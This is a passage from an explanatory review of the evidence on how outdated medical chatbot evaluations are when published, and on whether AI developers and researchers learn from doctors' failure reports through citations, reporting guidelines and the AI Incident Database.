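In an invented example, 80% of papers in early 2023 test model A and 20% test model B, and both models are one quarter old. A year later, model A has had no updates, so papers on it have a lag of five quarters. Model B's developer keeps updating it, so papers on it still have a lag of one quarter. If the mix of papers had stayed the same, the mean lag would now be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 quarters. But some researchers have switched to model B, so 40% of papers now test A and 60% test B, and the mean lag is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6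 × 1 = 2.6 quarters. The mean lag has grown by 1.6 quarters, half the 3.2 it would have grown without the switch.

In the real data, the lag grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter. If medical researchers had kept testing the 2023 mix of models, it would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. Switching to newer models therefore cancelled about 56% of the growth (95% confidence interval 50% to 65%), which means researchers switched at little more than half the pace needed to keep the lag steady.

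### What an abstract leaves out

Using titles and abstracts let the team cover thousands of papers, but only about half of the papers name a model there. The share was 87% for studies that compare models, 69% for randomised trials and 36% for preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Some model names also have other meanings in medicine. The team flagged about 12% of the matches for "Gemini" because they appeared near words that suggested a clinical trial's name or a part of the body. Such doubtful matches affected only 2% of all records.

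Some of the measured lag may come from abstracts that identify the model only as "ChatGPT". Bin Tareaf and colleagues put GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT in one family, which appeared in 2,070 records with a median lag of eight quarters. A paper with such an abstract apparently counts as a test of this old family, even if GPT-5 is named in its methods section.

The team's method can also understate the lag. It assumes that a paper naming GPT-4 tested the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, although the researchers may have run their tests a year earlier. When the team instead assumed that everyone had used the earliest release in each family, the lag grew about twice as fast, by 0.673 quarters per quarter.

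These problems matter most for randomised trials, in which chance decides who uses the AI. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 62% named a family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% for preprints. The other 22 trials, on families still receiving updates, had about the same lag as other kinds of study. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag because of the models researchers choose, not because trials take a long time.

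The data don't support so firm a conclusion. The team's formula uses only the model's name and the quarter of publication. Two papers published in the same quarter that name the same model get the same lag, even if one took two months and the other took two years. A trial that began with the current ChatGPT in spring 2023 and came out in 2025 would count as having chosen a discontinued model. Half of the trials also gave no version in the abstract, so some may be in the discontinued group only because their abstracts used the name "ChatGPT". The team acknowledges that 22 trials are too few to rule out an effect of time. The size of the gap is also uncertain. After adjustment for publication date, trials were 4.6 quarters behind by one statistical method and 1.6 by another, and the smaller difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

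### Before and after the manuscript reaches the journal

In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications between 2023 and November 2026, counting a preprint and its later journal article separately. All of them evaluated general-purpose models, mostly on health questions. Gabashvili looked for the model's version in the full text where possible and left out papers that didn't identify it well enough, which should reduce the problem of papers naming only "ChatGPT" as the model tested.

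The newest model in each paper had a median age of 474 days at publication. The median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 482 in 2024 and 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. This levelling off is compatible with the rising mean that Bin Tareaf and colleagues found, because a few very late papers can raise the mean without changing the median. In Gabashvili's data, a tenth of papers in 2025 tested models at least 996 days old, and a tenth in 2026 tested models at least 1,295 days old.

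Gabashvili reports a similar figure from Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026). In 5,343 medical papers that named a specific generative AI model, the newest model in each paper had a median age of 14.2 months, and newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. Gabashvili's health-related papers had the same median. The two collections probably share many papers, so the match is more a check on the counting than independent confirmation.

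Gabashvili examined 545 journal articles that gave the date the journal received the manuscript. The median model was already 299 days old on that date, and the median article then took another 137 days to appear online.

The following example is invented but uses exactly these intervals. A developer releases a model on 1 January 2025 and its successor on 1 August. In April, a team of paediatricians decides to test the first model's advice on fever. They collect and rate the answers over the summer, then send the paper to a journal that rejects it in early October. A second journal receives the manuscript on 27 October, when the model is 299 days old, and publishes it on 13 March 2026, when the model is 436 days old. If the second journal had published the paper on the day it received it, that would have saved 137 days, or 31% of the total, but the paper would still have come out after the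 successor.

Gabashvili found that, among articles published after a successor to the tested model was released, 80.6% reached the journal when the successor was already out. Gabashvili also compared the articles that tested the oldest models with those that tested the newest, and 84% of the difference in average model age already existed when the journals received them.

### Slow review, late choice or faster releases?

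Peer review at the publishing journal typically accounts for less than a third of a model's age at publication. Peer review's total share may be larger, because the time before receipt can include months at journals that rejected the manuscript. A minority of papers took much longer than the median, including 25 that were published at least a year after receipt.

Preprints offer some evidence that the choice of model matters. The models they tested had a median age of 218 days at posting, compared with 299 days for journal manuscripts at receipt, before formal review at that journal began. After adjustment for the year and how Gabashvili found the papers, the difference in means was 109 days. It disappeared in a fuller analysis that also adjusted for which model each paper tested, but the model and the date together largely determine the model's age, so there was little difference left to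 detect. Teams that post preprints may choose newer models, or they may work faster, possibly because they don't need human raters. Gabashvili found no significant difference in model age between human and automated assessment after adjusting for other factors, but that comparison is weak because the type of assessment was clear for only 40% of the papers.

Faster releases can make a paper outdated even if researchers and journals work as quickly as before. Between 2025 and 2026, the median age of the models in Gabashvili's collection fell slightly, but the share of papers published after a successor's release rose from 91.9% to 97.0%. Gabashvili's method of collecting papers also changed over the period, which may explain part of the rise.

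In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them, and used another language model to separate papers that had used the cited model in their research from those that only mentioned it as background. Trišović defined a model's "lifespan" as the time during which its annual use stayed at or above half of its peak. For each year later that a model was released, it reached its peak 27% sooner and had a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have less than half the earlier model's lifespan (0.77³ ≈ 0.46).

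Models from 2019 reached peak use in research after about four years, and models from 2023 after about 18 months. A paper that evaluated a 2023 model and appeared after the typical lag would therefore have come out near that peak, too late to warn the model's first users but while many researchers could still have benefited from it.

The trend may look steeper than it is because the data end in 2025, so a 2023 model could enter the estimate only if its use had already peaked by then. Trišović repeated the analysis with different minimum observation periods, and the shortening weakened only modestly. The counts also include publication delay, because a model's use shows up only when the paper comes out.

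| Dataset | What it can separate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | The ageing of models from researchers' switch to newer ones | A late choice of model from a slow study |
| Gabashvili | Time before and after a journal receives the manuscript | Choosing a model, testing, writing and earlier rejections |
| Trišović | The growth and decline of each model's use in research | When researchers used a model from when they published |

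The evidence suggests that most of the delay occurs before the final journal receives the paper. Nobody yet knows how much of it comes from choosing an old model and how much from testing a new one slowly. As a remedy, Gabashvili suggests printing the date of the last evaluation in every paper. For the invented article, that date would show that the paediatricians finished testing in the summer of 2025, months before publication.

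### What a developer needs to repeat a failure

Suppose a paper reports that ChatGPT gave a dose of 400 milligrams when the guideline dose is 200. To reproduce the error, an engineer first has to know which model answered, and even "GPT-4" isn't precise enough. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that the name covered several versions that behaved differently. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions.

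Zhang was criticising a review that pooled studies of language models in mental health. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agreed that one model name can cover different versions, but said that the treatments combined in a medical review are rarely identical either. That is a reasonable defence of averaging results across versions, but it doesn't help an engineer, who may find a reported fault in one version and not in the next.

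When a model's name doesn't identify its version, the date of the test can help. How researchers accessed the model also matters, because a chatbot's website may add hidden instructions or a web search that a direct programming connection lacks. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) lists these details among those needed to reproduce a result, along with the system prompt, any additional components and the settings.

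One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers gave GPT-4o four emergency cases, 250 times each, at different temperatures. With examination findings included, the model's leading diagnosis was correct every time at temperature zero and 89.4% of the time at temperature one. The order of information in a prompt can also change accuracy by 5% to 18%, so a summary of the question cannot replace its exact wording.

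Finally, the engineer needs the full answer, the number of attempts, and the correct answer with its source. If the 400-milligram error appears in one answer out of ten, a single attempt will probably miss it, and the engineer would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If a paper reports only "incorrect", the engineer also can't tell whether the model used the wrong guideline or mistook a daily total for a single dose.

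Ko and colleagues reviewed 74 reports of randomised trials of generative AI in medicine. Only 17 (23%) fully reported the model version, 20 (27%) gave the system prompt, and 27 (36%) either fully described how the researchers had looked for the AI's errors and what they had found, or explained why they hadn't looked.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues give a higher figure, finding that 50% of the trials that named a model specified a version. They accepted any version identifier, access date or similar detail in the title or abstract. Ko and colleagues read the full reports but applied a stricter test, which included whether the version had changed during the trial. For studies that compared models, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' figure was 83%. Among all papers that named a model, the share that specified a version rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026.

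### What the reporting guidelines ask for

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is a 12-item guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Its makers consulted 531 people, including clinicians and researchers (Huo, 2025). Six journals published it at the same time, according to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines. Under the *CHART Checklist*, researchers should report the name, version identifier and release date of each model and chatbot. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice on vitamin D for children, CHART also covers how researchers developed and entered their prompts, what they treated as a correct answer, whether they archived the responses, and which answers could cause harm.

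*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) applies to a wider range of studies, including those that develop or adapt a model. Researchers who follow it should report the model's name, version and last date of training, along with details of prompts and outputs. Depending on the type of study, they should also describe the model's architecture, fine-tuning and alignment. A hospital team can report the last date of training only if the developer has disclosed it, but it can always save its own prompts and the model's answers.

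Unlike the other two guidelines, CONSORT-AI was designed specifically for randomised trials. It was written in 2020 for conventional medical AI, and it lists the version among the details to report, but not the system prompt or temperature. Nine of the 74 trial reports cited CONSORT-AI and one cited TRIPOD-LLM. The reports that cited CONSORT-AI gave the version no more often than the others, so a guideline may achieve little unless journals check each item. Journals could make checking easier by sending a paper to reviewers only after its authors have attached the prompts and full answers.

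### When an old failure is still useful

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of medical AI tools whose latest tests were from February. In a blog post, *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad calls the paper "already obsolete" and says academic medicine is too slow to study these products. The paper was fast for the field, since the median model in Gabashvili's collection was more than 15 months old at publication.

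Prasad's objection is strong for rankings. If Gemini beat ChatGPT in February, that result is little help to a doctor choosing between them after both have changed. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* similarly warns that its results describe answers from a particular period, not a permanent ranking.

A fault found in one version of a model can persist in later versions. ChatGPT invented precedents cited in *Mata v. Avianca* in early 2023, and lawyers using newer tools were still filing invented citations in 2025. In Anthropic's tests of successive Claude models on suicide and self-harm, a failure became less common but did not disappear. In both examples, the developer could still have learned what to look for in the newer model from a report of the older one's failure, although the old failure rate would have been misleading.

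These examples concern well-known, broad failures. A narrow one, such as a wrong dose for a single drug, may disappear with the next version or return in a later one. Developers can check by running the original prompts on the new model. Even if only 10% of 200 published faults survived, rerunning all 200 prompts would find about 20 current ones. This takes little effort when a computer can check the answer, as with a dose. It takes more when a doctor has to judge whether the advice on a fever is safe.

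If a new model correctly answers a published question that an older model got wrong, that doesn't prove the underlying problem is fixed, because the question and its answer may have been in the new model's training data. Testers can reduce this risk by rewording the question or changing details such as a child's weight or the drug, but only if the paper includes the original question.

### Faster papers and tests that can be repeated

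The simplest way to save time is to post a preprint on the day of submission. The invented fever paper would then have appeared on 27 October instead of 13 March. A preprint hasn't been through peer review, but a developer can check a reported failure by running the prompt, so early release is less risky than it would be for a claim about a new drug.

Gabashvili goes further and proposes releasing the evidence separately from the article, where sharing is permitted. Researchers would first publish a versioned file with the model identifiers, test dates, methods, code and outputs, and the reviewed article would follow. Gabashvili hasn't tested this, but such a file might be more useful to a developer than the article. The paediatricians in the example could have released theirs at the end of the summer.

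Researchers could also run living evaluations, which they would update as new models appear. Bin Tareaf and colleagues have published the code for their literature survey so anyone can rerun it, and they recommend that reviews in this field work the same way. Most of their survey runs automatically, but someone has to add the models' release dates by hand. A living test of medical advice would also need doctors to rate the new answers each time, or an automated rating that doctors had checked.

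For randomised trials, Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest naming the newest available model when registering the trial plan, and then adapting. Researchers could instead treat the model as a replaceable part and test a way of working, such as a doctor consulting a chatbot before making a diagnosis. The result could then remain relevant after the first model is gone. The researchers would have to record each change of model, or nobody could tell which version caused a particular error.

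Replacing the model during a trial makes rare failures even harder to find. The median trial in the review by Ko and colleagues had 100 participants, so with two equal groups about 50 people would use the AI. If a fault affects one user in 50, there is a 36% chance that none of them will encounter it. If the researchers replace the model halfway through, only 25 people use each version, and the chance of missing a fault that is in only one version rises to 60%. A trial that allows the model to be replaced would therefore also need a fixed set of test questions, which the researchers could put to each new version before any patient used it.

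## Do AI researchers cite the specialist literature?

A developer can rerun the prompts from a medical paper only if someone at the company knows the paper exists. Outsiders can't see what a company's engineers read, but they can see what AI researchers cite in published papers. Many of these researchers work for developers, and others join these companies from universities. Bibliometrics, the measurement of research through publications and citations, uses reference lists to estimate how much one field draws on another.

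### How to measure a citation flow

To measure how much AI research draws on medicine, a researcher can collect AI papers and look up the field of each paper they cite, which a program has usually guessed from the title and abstract. Citations from AI papers to medical papers, called outgoing citations, help to answer whether AI researchers read what doctors find. Incoming citations, from medical papers to AI papers, only show what doctors take from AI research.

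The Citation Field Diversity Index turns a set of citations into one number:

index = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Each p is the share of citations that goes to one field. If 80% go to computer science, 10% to linguistics and 10% to medicine, the index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. This is also the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. The index is 0 if every citation goes to one field. With 23 fields, its maximum is about 0.96, when all receive equal shares.

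The index does not depend on which fields receive the citations, so AI researchers could stop citing medicine altogether and it would hardly change. If medicine's 10% went to mathematics instead, the index would still be 0.34. If it went to linguistics, which would then have 20%, the index would fall only to 0.32.

Shares can also mislead when a field is growing. In an invented example, AI researchers make 1,000 citations in one year, 50 of them to medical papers. Thirty years later they make 100,000, of which 1,000 are to medical papers. Medicine's share has dropped from 5% to 1%, but AI researchers now cite medicine 20 times as often. Since a developer may need only one good report of a fault, the number of medical papers that reach AI researchers matters at least as much as their share.

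### Language processing before ChatGPT

The longest record comes from natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language and produced chatbots. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced 3.1 million outgoing and 1.8 million incoming citations for about 77,000 papers from the field's main archive, dated 1965 to 2022. According to the paper's summary, its index of citation diversity across fields fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but the detailed results give 0.31 as the figure for incoming citations. The index for outgoing citations fell by about 0.18 between 1980 and 2020.

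The share of outgoing citations that went to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Over the whole period, computer science received 81.8%, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. The other 18 fields, which include medicine and law, received the remaining 4.2%. Medicine is the largest field in the database the team used, with 45.7 million papers to computer science's 15.1 million.

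The formula gives an index of about 0.32 for these shares, but Wahle and colleagues report 0.57 for outgoing citations overall. They may have counted each cited paper once, however often the field cited it. The classifier that assigns field labels is also right only 86% of the time, and a paper with two labels counts once for each, so a citation of a medical paper about chatbots could add one to medicine and one to computer science. Medicine and law receive so few citations that errors of this size could change their shares considerably, but they are much less likely to account for a rise from 54% to 83%.

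Part of that rise may reflect the growth of a young field. In 1980 only 5% of the citations in language-processing papers went to other language-processing papers, probably because there were few to cite. By 2020 the share was 40%, and in 2022 it matched the average for other fields. Language-processing papers are more unusual in how much they cite computer science and how little they cite psychology, which gets a share of their citations five percentage points below the average across fields.

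Nearly all of these language-processing papers came out before ChatGPT, so they could not have cited the thousands of chatbot evaluations that doctors wrote from 2023 onwards. The study shows the field's citation habits at the time those evaluations began to appear.

### What AI researchers missed in law

In *The Law and NLP*, Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023) read 171 papers that cited a well-known overview of language processing for law. Only one was a law review article, and about 10% were mainly interdisciplinary. This suggests that legal scholars weren't reading the AI research, but leaves open whether AI researchers were reading legal scholarship.

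The tasks that the AI researchers chose are better evidence on that question. The most popular, in 20% of the papers, was predicting a court's judgment. A program typically takes the facts of a case from the judge's written opinion and predicts who won. But judges often write their account of the facts with the outcome already in mind, so the text is slanted towards the answer. Many lawyers would have spotted this problem. Mahari and colleagues also point out that research on recommending precedents had largely ignored whether later courts had overturned them. A lawyer who relied on such a tool could cite a real case that is no longer good law.

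In these examples, AI researchers lacked knowledge that any practising lawyer has. This suggests that a failure report from a lawyer could have told them something new, though lacking that knowledge isn't quite the same as missing a report. The review covers only papers that cited one overview and leaves out unpublished work at companies, where lawyers may have had more influence.

### Do industry-funded papers look further afield?

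Developers fund some of the research at AI conferences, so it matters whether that research draws on a wider range of fields than other research does. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. They identified funders from the acknowledgements and counted any that were neither public nor non-profit as industry. Industry funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022.

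AI researchers mostly cited computer science, whatever their funding. Eight of the ten fields that these papers cited most were branches of it. Together, the ten fields received 77% of the citations in industry-funded papers, 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in unfunded papers. The differences are small, and the ten fields appear to be the ones that industry-funded papers cited most, which would by itself raise the figure for those papers.

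The "greater insularity" in the title refers mainly to who funded the cited work. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average across the three groups. But the other two groups favoured papers from their own group even more strongly, so this is weak evidence that industry funding makes researchers insular.

Gnewuch and Ruas also found that AI papers most often cite work published two years earlier. Medical evaluations typically test models that are more than a year old by the time the evaluation is published. If AI papers cited these evaluations with the same two-year lag, citations would peak when the tested models were over three years old.

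*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to 2024. It covers 106,622 papers from 13 conferences, divided into five subfields: general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web search. It measures the spread of citations with Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, which, like the diversity index, rises as citations are distributed more evenly over more fields.

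The paper's detailed results don't clearly support its summary, which describes AI research as relying more and more on outside disciplines. The entropy of papers' references across categories averaged about 1.9 in machine learning and about 1.5 in the other subfields, and it stayed largely unchanged over time. (The paper labels the two directions of citation inconsistently, but neither shows much change.) The categories are also narrow enough to separate branches of computing. With natural logarithms, a paper that divides its references equally among three of those branches has an entropy of 1.1 without citing anything outside computing.

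Citation patterns within AI did change. Li and colleagues compared the citations between subfields with the number they would expect if researchers cited at random. Over the whole period, language-processing papers cited their own subfield 4.6 times as often as expected. By this measure, most subfields cited themselves less over time, though computer vision cited itself more. A language-processing researcher who now cites machine learning is less isolated within AI, but no more connected to medical research.

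The outside fields linked to language processing were mainly linguistics, psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Machine learning took about 30% of its outside references from statistical disciplines. Biomedical engineering appears among the fields that use machine learning, but there is no sign that machine learning research cites it much. Some of the field labels are hard to believe. For example, computational mechanics, a branch of engineering, appears as a leading source for research on web search.

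*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined citations in the other direction, using data on 227 million scholarly works from all disciplines. Papers that used AI as a research method were more likely than others to cite computer science, but no more likely to cite fields other than their own. A doctor who tests a chatbot will probably cite the computer scientists who built it, but these studies give no evidence that they are as likely to cite the doctor.

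### Safety research at companies and universities

Most AI papers are not about failures, so general citation patterns may be a poor guide to what researchers cite when their job is to find failures. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, focused on safety and reliability research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

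To find the safety research, the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "testing" and "risk", which removed about half of the papers. One of OpenAI's language models then checked whether each remaining paper was safety research, which left 1,178. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to just one of eight categories, including alignment, testing, and ethics and bias. Company research was concentrated in alignment and testing, mostly of models before release.

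The team used a separate keyword search to find papers on high-stakes uses and risks of AI products. This search produced the study's best-known result, that only 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578) dealt with these topics. The percentages are of all the generative AI papers, not of the 1,178 on safety. These counts divide credit by authorship, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

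| Topic | Some of the words searched for | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | misinformation, disinformation, phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, factual errors, coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Influence on users | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive | 16 | 6 |

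The medical count is almost certainly too low, because it would miss a paper that mentioned patients, doctors or drug doses but none of the listed words. For example, the title *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* contains none of them. Legal work had no category, so a paper on invented precedents would count only if it used a word such as "hallucinations".

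A paper that mentions clinicians may not be about failures. Only 26% of the papers found with the medical keywords also counted as safety research. If the same share holds for the 62 medical papers, about 16 were safety research, published over just more than five years by 11 of the most important institutions in the field. Even if the true number is several times higher, it is far smaller than the thousands of chatbot evaluations in medical journals.

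Companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which make up 1.6% of their output, compared with 0.8% for universities. Invented facts are a problem for every customer, so companies have a commercial reason to study them, whereas a wrong antibiotic dose affects far fewer people. The companies' nine medical papers had received 1,239 citations, more than the 880 for the universities' 53.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with extreme future risks. They want companies to give outside researchers access to data on how people use AI products, and the low percentages support their case. But the percentages measure what companies publish, and a company can study a problem without publishing on it. The team acknowledges in a footnote that companies revise their models in response to red-teaming and users' experience.

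The study also excluded Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's tests, limits and safeguards at release, along with product promotions and blog posts that repeated a paper. This is reasonable in a study of research papers, but a system card is one of the most likely places for a developer to describe a medical test or explain why it added one. If OpenAI had based tests on medical papers and described those tests only in a system card, the study would have missed the papers' influence.

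### Why a conference might turn down a failure report

In the last section's invented example, paediatricians tested a chatbot's advice on fever and sent their paper to a medical journal. If they had sent it to a machine-learning conference instead, and the conference had accepted it, engineers would have been more likely to see it.

The reviewers would probably ask what was new about the method. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes a typical conference paper as one that takes a problem, demonstrates an algorithm or an analysis, and reports experiments. The paediatricians have a list of answers that could harm a child, but no algorithm. The same essay argues that conferences should make room for critical writing and that reviewers should give more credit for negative results. It recommends that reviewers prefer a simple idea that works, reported with two failures,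 to three combined ideas that achieve the same improvement without showing which of them helped.

In *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) distinguish between research that starts from a real-world problem and the more usual kind that starts from a method. They argue that reviewing, hiring and teaching in machine learning often hold back problem-driven research. Comparing acceptance rates would be a good way to test their claim about reviewing. If they are right, the paediatricians' chances are worse still, because the research they defend produces new algorithms and a failure report usually doesn't.

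*Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which analyses the most cited papers from two leading conferences, points out that researchers write their submissions to persuade reviewers from their own community. Acceptance at these conferences also counts towards a researcher's reputation. A young engineer who wants a job may therefore choose to develop a new training method rather than spend a year checking doses with a pharmacist, even if checking doses would prevent more harm.

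Human judgement is also rare in the safety papers that conferences do accept. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics, which are scores a computer can calculate. Having fifteen doctors read 888 answers, as Draelos and colleagues did, would be unusual at these conferences.

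Silva also reports that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Much of this difference comes from how the classes were defined. Each paper could belong to only one class. Ethics research meant work on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, while safety research meant work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A paper on a chatbot's harmful advice to parents could easily have been classed as ethics. The definitions have less effect on the figure for automated metrics.

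Conferences have some good reasons for their preferences. Machine-learning reviewers usually can't tell whether advice about a feverish baby is safe, while a medical journal can find reviewers who can. A result about one version of one chatbot may also be out of date by the time of the conference, whereas a new training method could be useful for years. The paediatricians could meet both objections by turning their questions into a test that anyone can run on a new model, with the correct answers and the reasons for them. But this takes more work, and their hospitals may give them little credit for it.

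In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), Markus and Gilardi analysed more than 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. Teams that mixed disciplines were still more likely to address social and ethical concerns, but teams of only computer scientists produced a growing share of this work. That could help failure reports reach developers, since engineers who already care about harm may be more willing to read about it. But they might also choose test questions without asking anyone who treats patients, and miss faults that only a specialist would notice.

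### A health study that AI researchers did notice

Some specialist findings do reach AI researchers. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 papers on bias in AI. The most cited, with 5,913 citations, was by Obermeyer and colleagues. It found that an algorithm American health systems used to select patients for extra care referred too few Black patients. Silva lists this study among the investigations of real products that gave rise to research on AI ethics, a field that now has its own conferences.

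The study had an advantage over most failure reports because Obermeyer and colleagues also found the cause. The algorithm used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how ill they were, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. An engineer who read this knew what to change and could check other algorithms for the same mistake. A report that a chatbot gave the wrong dose in 12 of 60 cases doesn't show an engineer what to fix, though a finding that it confuses daily totals with single doses might.

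It is also an exceptional case, since half of the 692 papers had nine citations or fewer. The 5,913 citations come from every discipline, so they don't show how many AI researchers took notice. Shrestha and colleagues also counted how often the 692 papers cited one another. For each citation from within the collection, health papers had about 77 citations overall, compared with 28 for papers on fairness in general. This suggests that much of the health papers' audience was outside research on AI bias, quite possibly in medicine.

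### What citations miss

Failure reports can influence a model without being cited. An engineer may add a paper's questions to an internal test and never cite the paper, because the aim is to improve a product, not to publish. Developers also employ specialists, who may draw on what they have read in their own journals when they write tests. The clinicians who wrote criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, may have used what they had learned from failure reports.

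The public record may also be shrinking. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the institutions they studied published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of conference papers with industry funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. They suggest that companies are instead publishing technical reports on their own websites or on preprint servers.

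Databases cover such reports unevenly. When Strauss and colleagues collected their data, OpenAlex, a large open index of research, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they took them from the company's website. A search of OpenAlex alone would have found no citations from Anthropic to medical research or any other field.

Citations can also exaggerate influence. Many papers open by saying that chatbots make mistakes in medicine and citing several studies. The researchers may have read only the titles. An engineer learns from such a citation that a problem exists, which most engineers already know. The citation doesn't mean that anyone has looked at the questions and answers in those studies.

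### Following the failure reports themselves

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether machine-learning conference papers or system cards cite failure reports from medicine or law. Studies of citation flows measure the share of citations that goes to each field, which doesn't show whether researchers cite particular papers. AI researchers could send 83% of their citations to computer science and still cite every important paper on wrong doses, or send half to medicine and cite none of those papers.

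Such a study wouldn't be especially difficult. Researchers could pick out the failure reports among the medical papers that Bin Tareaf and colleagues collected, list the papers that cite those reports, and count how many appeared at machine-learning conferences or came from a developer. They would then have to read the passage around each citation to separate papers that used the questions or findings from papers that mentioned them in passing. For system cards, they could search the text for the names of the papers and their test sets.

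Citation rates are hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose that 5% of doctors' failure papers are cited in machine-learning conference papers within two years. That figure alone wouldn't show that AI researchers overlook doctors' work, because most papers in any field receive few citations. If 30% of similar papers by computer scientists are cited there, AI researchers are probably overlooking work from outside their own circle. If the figure for computer scientists is also 5%, the low rate is more likely due to the subject, and publishing elsewhere wouldn't help the doctors much.

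A low citation count would not show that the papers had not reached developers, since they may have read them without citing them. A high count would show that a specialist's report can reach AI researchers through the literature alone, and the evidence would be stronger if the citing papers reused the doctors' questions.

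## Who learns from incident databases and legally required reports?

A doctor who documents a chatbot's failure can submit it to an incident database instead of waiting for an AI researcher to cite her paper. These databases are public collections of AI incidents, compiled mostly from press reports and submissions. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the best-known one, the AI Incident Database, in late 2018. He modeled it on aviation, where investigators publish what went wrong in a crash so that other airlines and manufacturers can avoid it.

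### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database through a web form, giving its title, author, date and full text. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. It defines a *report* as a single source, such as a news article or a court order. An *incident* is the editors' short account of an event, to which they can attach many reports. A later lawsuit over the same event is normally added as another report rather than a new incident.

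Before adding an incident to the database, an editor has to identify a specific event and an AI system, and find at least one source that supports the essential facts. The event must involve harm or a near miss that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI. The editors don't investigate whether the source is right, which is why many of their titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

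The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in the date, developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems involved. The entry has no field for the prompt, the model's answer or the correct answer. If a law firm hasn't disclosed which chatbot it used, the editor must not guess the developer. This is fair to the companies, but an engineer searching for her own company's failures won't find the case.

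Specialists give some incidents further labels. By 2024, they had classified 214 of more than 750 incidents by type of harm, and 188 by the system's goal, its technical method and the likely cause of the failure, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The second scheme is more useful to engineers, but it takes expert time and often some guesswork.

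The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort 1,600 of the database's incidents by risk, cause and severity. The team has spot-checked the results but hasn't completed a systematic validation, and it advises users to treat the trends as indicative.

### Who fills the databases?

In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's home page was number 1828. The total may be slightly lower because editors sometimes merge duplicates. According to Atherton (2026), *AI Incident Roundup*, editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up from Atherton's count of 108 between November 2025 and January 2026.

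These numbers partly measure the editors' own work. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, so he went back through the local press and added earlier cases. He warns that the resulting cluster doesn't show how common such videos are there. The AI Incident Database credits him with 902 incidents and the next named person with 93. Its only two named incident editors are Atherton, who has a doctorate in English, and McGregor. They record what a source alleges, so they don't need to know whether a drug dose, for example, was correct.

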